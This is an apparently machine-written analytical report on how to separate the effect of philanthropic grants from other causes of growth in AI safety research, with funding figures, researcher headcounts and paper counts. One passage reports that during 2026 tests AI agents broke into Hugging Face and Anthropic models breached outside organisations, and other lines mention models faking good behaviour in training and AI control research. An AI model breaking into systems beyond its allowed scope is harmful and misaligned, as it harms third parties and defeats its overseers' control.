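# Separating the Effect of Philanthropic Funding from Other Growth in AI Safety Research

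## The donors, the field and the question being asked

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, especially harm that neither their builders nor their users intended. Much of the current work concerns language models, the programs trained on large bodies of text that underlie products such as ChatGPT. A central worry is misalignment, the possibility that a system will pursue goals no one gave it. The 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) give a fair picture of the technical work. Researchers look for inputs that make a model break its developers' rules, stress-test methods for monitoring models that their operators do not trust, experiment on models that pretend to behave well during training, and try to understand what happens inside a neural network. Others in the field work on policy, law and company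 practice.

Private donors pay for part of this research. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It began funding the subject in 2015, when a few other philanthropists were already doing so. Since then the number of researchers has grown many times over, language models have become famous, and governments and AI companies have begun to pay for safety work themselves. Coefficient Giving (2025) says that, beginning seven years before ChatGPT, it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". The dates are right, but it is much harder to establish whether its funding jumpstarted the field, because a field can grow after a grant for other reasons.

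### The money, 2015 to 2026

The new money of 2015 came first from Elon Musk. That January, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. Well-known AI researchers signed it, Musk pledged $10 million, and the institute held a grant competition. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, it picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million for up to three years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the roughly $6 million the institute had meant to award in this round. The winning projects at Berkeley and Oxford on learning human preferences from behaviour fall squarely within what people now call AI safety, while others dealt with the economics of automation or human control of weapons.

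Open Philanthropy then made its first big university grant in August 2016. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) describes an award of $5,555,550 over five years to launch a research centre under Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* describes a January 2021 renewal that more than doubled the award to $11,955,246, again over five years.

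Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy had started funding individual doctoral students. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) lists the first seven fellows, and its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022) gives figures for the later classes.

| Class | Students | Approximate support over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 |
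| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 |

That makes 40 students and about $8.7 million. The Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy split the cost of five of the 2022 fellows equally. The institute has run its own fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs since 2021, but according to its *Fellowships* page, applications are paused for autumn 2026.

The sums rose steeply after that. In 2024 Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research, a pace its leadership soon called too slow. Its request for technical proposals, which closed to most applicants in April 2025, set aside about $40 million for five months of grantmaking. Grants could range from $50,000 to $5 million and cover anything from fees for using commercial models to founding a new organisation. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which brings people into work on catastrophic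 risks, now mostly AI, says it gave over $150 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and field-building combined. It committed another $352 million in August 2026 alone and expects to pass $1 billion for the year.

Other donors give less than Coefficient Giving, but their contributions are still substantial. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of best guesses from public information, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million. The next largest donors are Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at $60 million; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn finances, at $35 million; and the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic at $30 million. These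 figures count some money twice because donors also give through one another. The bulletin's figure for Coefficient Giving differs from Coefficient Giving's own, which covers a different selection of grants.

For attribution, how this spending grew over time matters more than the latest total. Anyone who was already working on AI safety in 2024 joined the field when budgets were much smaller, so a billion dollars of spending in 2026 cannot explain why they joined.

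### What a grant buys

Dollar totals also lump together grants that work on people in different ways and at different points in their careers.

A professor who receives a research grant already has a post and a research programme. The grant may change what the professor works on, and it may pay for students and postdocs who learn the subject, but it may do neither. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) records a growing concern about proposals that nominally address safety while the researchers carry on with work they would have done anyway. Such relabelling adds a grantee without adding anyone to the field. The size of a grant also limits what it can do. Many of the 2015 projects had about $60,000 a year to spend, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost.

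Support for students reaches people while they are still choosing a topic. A good machine learning student can usually find another way to pay for a doctorate, so the money is more likely to change the thesis topic than the decision to do a doctorate. *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) offered an annual stipend of $40,000 plus tuition and fees for up to five years, and welcomed applications from students who already had funding. For those students, the fellowship replaces one source of income with another, so any effect has to come through something else, such as freedom from the topic of a supervisor's grant or the company of the other fellows. Any effect is also slow to appear, because a student who starts in 2021 may not take a first job until 2026.

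Field-building programmes target people who are not yet in the field. They include BlueDot Impact's online courses, 80,000 Hours' career advice, university reading groups, workshops, and mentorship schemes such as MATS, which according to Open Philanthropy trains more than 100 aspiring researchers a year. Without the grant, a participant would probably enter the field later, by another route, or never. It is also hard to isolate any one programme's contribution, because the same person may take a course, go to a workshop and then spend a summer with a mentor. All three organisers can truthfully report an alumna who now works on AI safety, so adding up their reports counts her three times.

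Some grants fit more than one description. The 2021 renewal for the Berkeley centre paid for both research and student training, and the 2015 competition, which mostly funded research projects, also supported a summer programme. Some of the largest recent awards go to organisations that employ researchers directly, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research group under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research. These awards create jobs, much as a research grant does when it pays for postdocs. Whether they add researchers to the field depends on where the new staff would otherwise have been. If someone leaves one safety team to join another, the field does not grow until the first team finds a replacement.

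### Stating the question

How many people work on AI safety who would not have done so, or would have done so later, without the grants?

The effect of grants on the size of the AI safety field at a given date is *N* − *N*₀, where *N* is the number of people working in the field and *N*₀ is the number who would have been working in it if donors had made no grants. Dividing this effect by the growth in *N* since 2015 gives the share of growth that the grants caused. In a hypothetical case where the field grew from 100 people to 1,000 but would have reached 600 without donors, the grants account for 400 of the 900 added people, or 44%. Surveys and staff lists can give *N*, with some trouble over whom to include. The main difficulty is estimating *N*₀, which nobody can look up.

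The words "or later" mean that the question also covers people whom the grants only brought into the field sooner. Suppose that 300 of those 400 people would have arrived on their own within three years. Then the grants brought 300 people forward and added only 100 who would have stayed away for longer. Both effects can be valuable, especially to someone who thinks that the next few years matter most, but a single headcount doesn't distinguish between them. Counting researcher-years, the extra time that people spend in the field because of the grants, accounts for the difference. A person who arrives two years early contributes two researcher-years and adds nothing to the count after the date when they would have arrived anyway.

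"Without the grants" also needs a precise definition. For example, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute shared the costs of the five students, and if either donor had withdrawn, the other might have paid the full amount. In that case, removing one donor at a time would show no effect for either, while removing both would take away the fellowship. The effects of individual donors therefore need not add up to the effect of philanthropy as a whole, and researchers should state which they are estimating. For explaining how the field grew, the relevant comparison is between all philanthropic grants and none.

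People often answer one of two easier questions instead of this one. The first is whether the grants paid for good research. A professor can use a grant to write an excellent paper that would have appeared anyway, and a fellowship can draw in someone new whose papers are mediocre. Open Philanthropy explained its slow spending before 2025 partly by disappointment with the returns to past technical grants. That was a judgement about the value of the work, not about how many people the grants had brought into the field.

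The other substitute is whether funded people now work in the field. Funders like this measure because they can check it, but it gives *N* for only a small group and leaves out *N*₀. If nine of ten fellows work on AI safety, the fellowship may have caused anywhere from none to all nine of them to do so.

Open Philanthropy has drawn this distinction but found it hard to keep to. Its write-up of the Berkeley grant hoped that more researchers would work on safety topics "than otherwise would have", which is a claim about *N* − *N*₀. To check its judgement later, it also recorded a forecast, a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. Both conditions could be met even if the grant added no researchers to the field.

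### One student's fellowship

A hypothetical PhD student in machine learning receives a fellowship from a private donor in 2021. In 2024 she is working on the safety of language models.

The *counterfactual* is what she would have been doing in 2024 if the donor had not given her the fellowship. Her university might have paid for the same thesis. She might have worked on image recognition until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, then switched to language-model safety in 2023 along with many others. In that case, the fellowship brought her into the field about two years earlier but did not change the 2024 headcount. Or she might still have been working on image recognition. We cannot tell for certain from her record which of these would have happened, and asking her would help only partly, because she did not experience the alternative either.

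*Additionality* is the part of the outcome that would not have occurred without the grant. For one person, it makes sense only as a difference in probabilities. If a fellow had a 90% chance of working on AI safety in 2024 with the fellowship and a 60% chance without it, her expected additionality would be 0.3 of a researcher. If the same hypothetical probabilities held for all 40 fellows, the donor could expect 36 of them to be in the field and could claim credit for 12.

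Her chance without the money might be as high as 60% because the donor did not choose her at random. Open Philanthropy selected its 2021 fellows for academic ability and for interest in making the long-term impacts of AI "a central focus of their research". A difference between fellows and other doctoral students that exists before any money changes hands is a *selection effect*. Because of it, fellows would work in AI safety more often than other doctoral students even if the stipend did nothing.

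According to Open Philanthropy's profiles of the 2022 class, three of the eleven students had already interned at or worked with Russell's Berkeley centre, and Russell was advising a fourth. Someone assessing the fellowship alone should exclude this earlier interest as a selection effect, but should be more careful about excluding it when assessing philanthropy as a whole, because Open Philanthropy had paid to launch the centre where some of the interest may have formed.

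A *confounder* is a cause that raises both the funding and the number of researchers, and so makes the funding look more effective than it is. Progress in AI is an obvious candidate, because better language models can alarm a donor into offering more fellowships and also make students curious about how the models fail. The fellowship programme shows little sign of this, as the 2021 class, the first after the language model GPT-3 came out in 2020, was the smallest of the five. It is clear in the later totals. Coefficient Giving says it is giving more partly because it expects transformative AI sooner, and that it expects this partly because capabilities have progressed rapidly. Its spending and the number of researchers would therefore rise together whether or not the spending brought in more researchers.

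A *mediator* is a step between funding and researchers through which the funding has its effect. Suppose the fellowship pays for our student to attend a workshop, where she meets a researcher who later hires her into a government institute. An analyst who compares her only with students who made the same contact will find that the fellowship did little, because the comparison removes the route by which it worked. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the institute itself. If earlier grants helped create it, then counting everyone it employs as organic growth, the growth that would have happened without philanthropy, gives the donors too little credit. The analyst should adjust for confounders but not for mediators, and telling them apart requires knowing how events unfolded.

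Finally, the student shares an office with an unfunded student who, after two years of conversations with her, becomes interested in language-model safety and changes his thesis topic. This is a *spillover*, an effect of the grant on someone who did not receive it. Donors often intend spillovers. Open Philanthropy, for example, meant its fellowship to foster a community as well as to support individuals. But spillovers undermine the natural comparison between funded and unfunded students. In 2024 the two students are doing the same work, so the grant appears to have had no effect, even though it may have influenced both of them.

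## Deciding which researchers to count

Both students in that office now work on the safety of language models, but whether either belongs in *N* depends on how the analyst counts. A headcount of AI safety organisations omits them unless their supervisor's group is on the list. A count of authors includes them once they publish. A search for people who changed topic will find the unfunded student, who switched thesis topics, but may miss the fellow if she had published nothing before she took up safety. If the analyst instead measures safety's share of all machine-learning research, the two students raise it only if safety is gaining people faster than the rest of machine learning.

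The choice of which researchers to count can change the donors' apparent share of the growth several-fold, so an analyst should make it before looking at any estimate of the donors' effect.

### Staff of AI safety organisations

The most detailed public headcounts are Stephen McAleese's. For *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he listed organisations and estimated how many people at each worked full time on reducing existential risk from advanced AI. He used staff pages where he could, asked people who worked there, and for DeepMind counted the people who had written its safety publications. His totals were 277 technical researchers, with a range of 99 to 558, and 86 people in policy and other non-technical research, which he rounded to 300 and 100.

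In 2025 he repeated the exercise with a longer list of about 70 technical organisations and between 45 and 50 non-technical ones. For each he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then chose a number by judgement. His new totals, given in the forum thread *What happened to the 'only 400 people work in AI safety/governance' number*, were 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person working full time, or several part-timers whose hours add up to the same amount.

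The technical field grew from 300 to 600 in three years, a compound rate of about 26% a year. McAleese's figure is 21% because he fitted an exponential curve to every year from 2010 to 2025 instead of comparing two totals. At 21% a year, the field doubles in a little over three and a half years.

Neither rate measures hiring cleanly, because the 2022 and 2025 lists count different sets of people. The 2022 total includes a row of 80 "other" people, among them independent researchers, students and participants in training programmes, which the 2025 list lacks. Excluding that row lowers the 2022 figure to 197, which means the field tripled in three years, growing 45% a year. But the 2025 list also includes many groups that existed in 2022 but that McAleese did not count then. If those groups were as large in 2022 as in 2025, the 2022 figure should have been roughly 400, and growth since then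 has been only about 15% a year. McAleese's data therefore give annual growth of 15%, 26% or 45%, depending on which 2022 figure is used.

The estimates for earlier years are even less reliable. In 2022 McAleese assumed that each organisation had grown in a straight line from zero at its founding to its current size. In 2025 he gave each organisation its current size in every year of its existence, so his figures include 30 DeepMind safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This change, together with the longer list, raises the technical total for 2016 from under 50 to over 100. The new estimate for 2015 is about 50 people in the field. Someone who was around at the time suggested 30 at most, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Higher early figures flatten the curve, which helps explain why his fitted growth rate fell from 28% in the 2022 estimate to 21% in the 2025 one.

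The newer assumption complicates attribution because it counts all of an organisation's staff from its founding year, so the total can rise only when somebody founds an organisation. Anthropic's 40 technical safety staff all appear in 2021, although McAleese had put the number at 15 in 2022. Company hiring that followed ChatGPT's release therefore appears to predate it, and anyone who projects the pre-2022 trend forward will be extending a trend that the assumption partly created.

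80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes much faster growth, from "a few dozen" people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. A footnote credits these figures to McAleese's two counts and to one by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who has put the 2017 number at about 30, so they are not an independent check on McAleese. The 2017 and 2025 figures also come from different people using different lists. If 80,000 Hours had used McAleese's 2025 list for both years, it would have found about 220 people in 2017, half of them non-technical, and fivefold growth instead of thirtyfold. Actual growth was probably somewhere in between, since McAleese's method inflates the 2017 count and Todd's figure appears to cover only research groups.

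Dividing a programme's alumni by a headcount from another source can make the programme look responsible for nearly the whole field. According to the same 80,000 Hours article, nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot Impact's courses now have full-time AI safety roles. If the whole field numbered 1,100, BlueDot would have taught about nine in ten of the people in it. The field has grown since 2025, but the more likely explanation for this high share is that BlueDot counts jobs that McAleese does not.

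McAleese's lists include some university groups and company teams, but incompletely. His 2025 list gives the Berkeley centre 10 technical FTEs, whereas a researcher there estimated 18. It omits people who split their time between safety and other work on language models, and most of those who study safety in ordinary computer science departments without calling it safety. McAleese wrote in the 2024 thread that he suspected academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations tied to effective altruism, a movement to which many of the donors also have ties. He also wrote that the true total could be much higher than his model implied.

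Counting only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations overstates the donors' share of the field's growth. Donors mostly fund these organisations, so the count includes most of the growth they caused and little of the growth elsewhere. Suppose these organisations gained 500 people, 250 of whom would not have come without the grants. The donors then account for 50% of the growth. Suppose university departments and companies also gained 1,500 people, 150 of whom came because of the grants, through students and spillovers. Including them raises the donors' effect from 250 people to 400 but lowers their share of the growth to 20%.

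Even on McAleese's list, not every employer depends on grants. The largest technical entry is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs.

### Authors of AI safety papers

Counting papers includes university researchers. *Still a drop in the bucket*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, does this for AI research generally. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers six conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences.

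| Count | Papers searched | What qualifies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Making AI work as intended without bad side effects | About 45,000 articles; annual output up 312%; about 2% of AI research |
| Stanford HAI | Six AI conferences, 2019–2025 | Keywords for privacy, fairness, transparency, security and safety | 329 papers in 2019; 1,521 in 2025 |
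| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three machine-learning conferences, 2019–2026 | Safety of frontier AI, and misalignment | 9 papers in 2019; 999 in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS |

Most of the difference between these numbers comes from their definitions. ETO defines the subject as "ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects", and identifies articles with a classifier trained on samples that staff labelled by hand. Its definition covers bias in credit scoring and explanations of medical predictions as well as alignment, but leaves out most work on privacy and much of public policy. Stanford HAI's keywords do include privacy, which accounts for 248 of its 2025 papers, compared with 641 for security and safety. The narrow count excludes fairness, explainability and truthfulness, which it treats as separate classes.

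Under the broad definition, the leading producers differ from those that a headcount of safety organisations would suggest. ETO's *AI safety* page, which covers 2019 to 2024, puts Carnegie Mellon first with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. Robert Bosch, the car-parts maker, has 93. Articles with an American author grew by 66% over the period, those with a Chinese author by 365% and those with an Indian author by 1,481%. The big grantees, such as the Berkeley centre, MATS and Redwood Research, are American, so donors can hardly have paid for much of the growth elsewhere. But a good deal of that growth is also in work they never set out to support.

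The narrow count comes closer to what the donors wanted. For this count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a program to search the full text of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model to check each match. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a connection to one of these, as did 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with available text. Papers without a connection rose from 4 to 804. The connected papers include those from company laboratories such as DeepMind, so the number with a philanthropic link is smaller.

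This is good evidence that most of the recent growth in conference papers took place outside the organisations that donors support, but weaker evidence about what caused that growth. A doctoral student who took up safety after an online course may never mention the course in a paper, and the search also missed an estimated 10% of affiliations. Acknowledgements can also overstate a funder's effect. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, twelve times as many as the next philanthropic funder, but some of these papers would have been written without its money. The number of papers that exist because of its funding could therefore be higher or lower than 120.

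Conference counts also miss much of what donor-funded groups produce, because those groups often publish reports, preprints and blog posts. AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are misaligned, accounts for only 9 of the 2,328 papers in the narrow count, although it is the speciality of Redwood Research, one of the largest grantees. A comment under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites a study in which alignment preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, rose from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. If the forum posts grew much faster than the preprints, counting them would give donors more credit than a conference count does.

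Counting researchers from a list of papers requires deciding how many safety papers someone must have written to be included. McAleese (2022) fitted a curve to Alignment Forum posts that implies five people with one post for every person with two. If conference authors follow a similar pattern, requiring two safety papers instead of one would remove most of them. A low threshold makes the donors' share look smaller because it adds many people who helped once with a colleague's project, most of whom probably have no tie to a donor. A high threshold favours people whom a fellowship pays to work on safety for five years.

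### People who changed topic

A third option is to follow individual researchers and count those who moved into safety from other work. This is the natural measure for a grant meant to change what an established professor works on. It covers university and company staff equally well, if they publish.

The analyst has to decide how much a researcher's work must shift toward safety to count as a switch. One possible rule is that fewer than 10% of the researcher's papers were about safety in the three years before a given date and more than half were in the three years after. A finer method scores how similar each paper is to a safety topic, as the economist Kyle Myers has done for scientists' work and the topics that funders advertise. Either method detects a switch only if it lasts long enough to appear in published papers, so the count for 2026 will miss people who switched in 2025.

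Counting only researchers who switched topics leaves out people who had no earlier research topic, such as students who choose safety for their first project and people who come from jobs outside research. Fellowships and field-building programmes aim at these people, so the count understates what donors achieved through training, even where it measures the effect of their research grants well.

Changes in research topics also make it hard to decide whom to count. In the narrow conference count, adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to make a model fail, was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, before interpretability overtook it. Someone who once looked for altered images that fool a classifier may now look for prompts that get past a chatbot's restrictions. The new papers look like AI safety and the old ones may not, even though the researcher has studied much the same question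 throughout. Counting this as a switch to AI safety would attribute a change that did not happen to the influence of either donors or ChatGPT.

### Relabelling

A grant can also lead researchers to relabel their work without changing it. When Open Philanthropy became more concerned about this in 2017, it contrasted relabeled projects with attempts "to identify or solve open problems in AI control or reliability". An analyst can therefore check whether a paper works on one of those problems or only mentions it in the introduction.

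Relabelling can happen without dishonesty. A professor who studies how image classifiers behave on unfamiliar data can truthfully say that advanced AI will also need to be reliable on unfamiliar data, win a safety grant, and then write the papers they had already planned. The grant may still have had some effect, such as funding an extra student or adding a well-known name to the list of grantees, but the professor should not count as an addition to the field.

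Better causal methods do not solve this problem. If a donor chose grant recipients by lottery, winners and losers would otherwise be alike. If the winners then mentioned safety more often in their abstracts, the grant would have caused the difference, but a count based on abstracts would give a precise estimate of its effect on vocabulary rather than on the research itself. The narrow conference count relies on titles and abstracts, where researchers can most easily relabel their work.

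Relabelling can also make the donors' contribution look too small. Since ChatGPT's release, public attention, company jobs and government money have all made "AI safety" a more attractive label. Researchers who adopt it for those reasons inflate the growth that has nothing to do with philanthropy, whereas relabelling by grantees inflates the donors' share. A keyword search will also record researchers as new arrivals if they did safety research for years under names such as "robustness" and only later adopted the term.

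The best way to detect relabelling is to compare all the papers a researcher published in, say, the three years before applying for the grant, the grant period, and the three years after it ended. The first period should end at the application, not the award, because applicants may steer their work towards a call for proposals. Papers that appear in the first months of the grant usually report work done before it, so they belong with the earlier group.

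Two readers who know the field then judge each paper separately, without seeing its author, date, introduction or acknowledgements. They ask what problem the paper tries to solve, what experiments or proofs it contains, and whether its results would tell anyone something about controlling AI systems or making them reliable. The analyst writes down the criteria beforehand and reports how often the readers disagreed. Separately, someone records whether each title or abstract presents the paper as safety research. A hypothetical grantee might look like this:

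| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Title or abstract presents the paper as safety research | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Readers judge that the paper addresses a safety problem | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Someone who counted abstracts would conclude that the professor moved into safety and stayed. The readers found one additional safety paper during the grant and none afterwards. If their counts for before, during and after the grant had been 1, 6, 1, the professor would have done the promised work and returned to the old subject when the money ran out. Counts of 1, 6, 6 would indicate a lasting move, although they could not show whether the professor would have made it anyway. Counts of 6, 6, 6 would mean that the donor had funded someone already in the field, whom the grant may have helped to stay.

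With only ten papers per period, a single judgement shifts one person's result by ten percentage points, so the comparison is more informative across all the grantees of a programme. It should include similar researchers who did not get a grant, because machine learning was turning towards language models in the same years. It should also follow the grantees' students. A professor may carry on as before while a student funded by the grant becomes a safety researcher, and the student's later papers will not appear under the professor's name unless they still work together.

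### Safety's share of machine learning

Machine learning has grown very quickly, and measuring safety papers as a share of all machine learning papers shows whether safety has grown faster. The share also removes the effect of anything that increased work on all topics equally, such as larger conferences or more doctoral students. Both the safety count and the total include papers from university groups and company staff, but neither includes unpublished company work.

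Published estimates of the share show different trends. Stanford HAI finds that responsible-AI papers make up about 8% of papers at each of the four general conferences it tracks, and describes that share as flat since 2019. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the share rises from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The two figures of about 8% are similar only by coincidence. Fairness, privacy and attacks on classifiers were established subjects by 2019, so the Stanford category began large. Research on the dangers of frontier models had barely begun, and part of its growth since then may come from people studying older questions in newer models.

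The "flat" trend also includes some large swings. In the previous edition, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, Reuel (2025) reported that the share at NeurIPS fell from 13.8% to 9.0% between 2023 and 2024, while the share at ICML rose from 3.4% to 8.2%. In the newer edition, responsible-AI papers from the United States drop from 788 to 394 in a single year. The number of American researchers working on the subject can't plausibly have halved in that time. Keyword counts like these may be adequate for measuring a trend over six or seven years, but they are too erratic to show the effect of one year's grants.

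The choice of denominator also matters, because safety can keep its share of all AI research while its share of the part donors care about most falls. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that research on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. If safety research is urgent because of language models, an analyst might reasonably measure safety's share of language model research instead.

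Safety's share of machine learning researchers usually understates what donors achieved, because grants that add hundreds of people barely change it when companies are hiring thousands of others to build AI systems. Suppose that machine learning grows from 20,000 researchers to 80,000 and safety from 400 to 1,600. Safety has gained 1,200 researchers, and its share is 2% at both dates. If the share would have fallen to 1.5% without the grants, *N*₀ is 1,200, and the grants account for 400 of the researchers gained. An analyst who assumes instead that safety would have kept pace with machine learning anyway will set *N*₀ at 1,600 and conclude that the grants added nobody.

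## Listing the other causes of growth and how they interact

To choose between the two values of *N*₀, 1,200 and 1,600, an analyst needs to know what else was bringing people into AI safety and when it began. The table lists the main candidates. Some make people want to study safety, some pay for research, and some offer jobs, and they work at different speeds. A company can fill a vacancy within months if somebody suitable is available, whereas a student who became interested in safety in 2023 because of ChatGPT may still be writing a thesis.

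| Date | Cause | Size | Acts mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No budget | Interest, chiefly among researchers |
| 2021 | Founding of Anthropic | 40 technical safety staff by 2025 | Jobs |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | No budget | Interest |
| February 2023 | US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme | $20 million | Money |
| November 2023 | UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | Jobs |
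| December 2023 | OpenAI's grants with Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Money |
| 2024 | ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme (UK) | £59 million | Money |
| April 2024 | Canada's AI safety programme | C$50 million | Money |
| May 2024 | UK systemic safety grants | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | Money |
| December 2024 | Anthropic's fellows programme | Stipends and mentors | Money, and a route to jobs |
| July 2025 | UK Alignment Project | £15 million, later £27 million | Money |
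| July 2026 | AI agents' break-ins come to light | No budget | Interest |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's safety fellowship | Stipends, computing and mentors | Money, and a route to jobs |

### Capability shocks

GPT-3 was a capability shock, a sudden and visible advance in AI that changes what researchers want to study. OpenAI first offered it to developers through a waiting list, so its early audience was small and consisted mostly of people who already followed machine learning. ChatGPT reached a much wider audience, because a doctoral student in image recognition, a government minister or the head of a foundation could try it on the evening it came out. Neither release came with money for safety research, but money and jobs followed later as institutions reacted.

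The shocks of 2026 were safety failures as well as displays of capability. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during tests. Such incidents may draw people to safety in particular, whereas ChatGPT drew them to language models in general, including work on making the models more powerful.

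The break-ins came too late to explain any growth up to 2025, but they will make growth over the next few years harder to explain. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, a month after the attack. The attack probably did not prompt the commitment, because a funder can hardly prepare that much grantmaking in a month. But if many people join the field in 2027, the money and the break-ins will both be plausible explanations.

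### Government money

Philanthropy partly funded the American programme from the start. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, offered $10 million in each of two years for about nine projects a year under *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Its partners were Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, and Good Ventures. If the $20 million total included that grant and the donors gave nothing more, NSF's own share was $15 million, or three-quarters. The call for proposals appeared three months after ChatGPT's release. A federal agency and an outside donor probably need longer than that to agree on a joint programme, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused it.

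NSF alone chose the projects, though the donors could observe the review. NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 of them. Most concern robots, vehicles, power systems or the theory of machines that learn by trial and error. A Harvard team proposed to study generative AI, and a team from UCLA and Illinois proposed to check AI programs that generate sequences. All 11 fit ETO's broad definition of safety, but few would qualify for a count limited to misalignment and frontier models.

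The British government offers jobs as well as grants. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who may already have worked on safety.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 300 applications for its systemic safety grants and chose 20, according to its *Strengthening AI resilience*. The projects cover a wide range of subjects, including AI risk training for union workers, privacy in wearable devices and the safety of agents that operate a computer. The UK government's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) says the programme aimed to build a community of researchers focused on the subject, so it was partly field-building. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes another £5 million for projects on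 threats such as the misuse of AI, again at up to £200,000 each.

The Alignment Project is much closer to what the donors fund. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The grantees include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could control AI systems. A project like that can bring an established professor into the field, at least part-time. The programme may also turn out to be a single round of funding. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but the institute now thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

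A capability shock reduced one kind of safety funding at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme of that name has £59 million, and ARIA had planned to award £18 million of it to a single non-profit for machine-learning research. ARIA abandoned that competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme director David Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities he had meant to pay for would soon arrive anyway. ARIA turned instead to tools for mathematical proof, so the researchers whom the non-profit would have hired lost a possible job.

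Canada's figures differ greatly depending on whether the analyst counts the money announced or the money spent. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) reports that the government promised C$50 million in April 2024, including C$27 million for a research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research institute. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. That is 9% of the C$27 million. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes the first ten grants. Each was worth C$100,000 and could support up to two postdocs for a year, so together they paid for at most 20 postdocs.

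Even those 20 might not count, because the Canadian programme began with different concerns from the donors'. Its co-directors said in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) that they would start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI might threaten humanity's survival.

### Company jobs and grants

Companies affect the field mainly by hiring. Their safety teams give students reason to expect a career, and companies can pay more than universities. But a company can also close a team. OpenAI announced its safety fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). A closure shrinks the field only if the staff leave safety research, and some may join grant-funded groups instead.

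Companies also fund outside researchers. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a partnership between OpenAI and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Universities, non-profits and individuals could get between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get $150,000 for one year, including a $75,000 stipend. The stipend was nearly twice what Open Philanthropy's fellowship had offered, though Open Philanthropy paid for up to five years. OpenAI said it especially wanted to attract newcomers, so it was competing with the donors for the same students.

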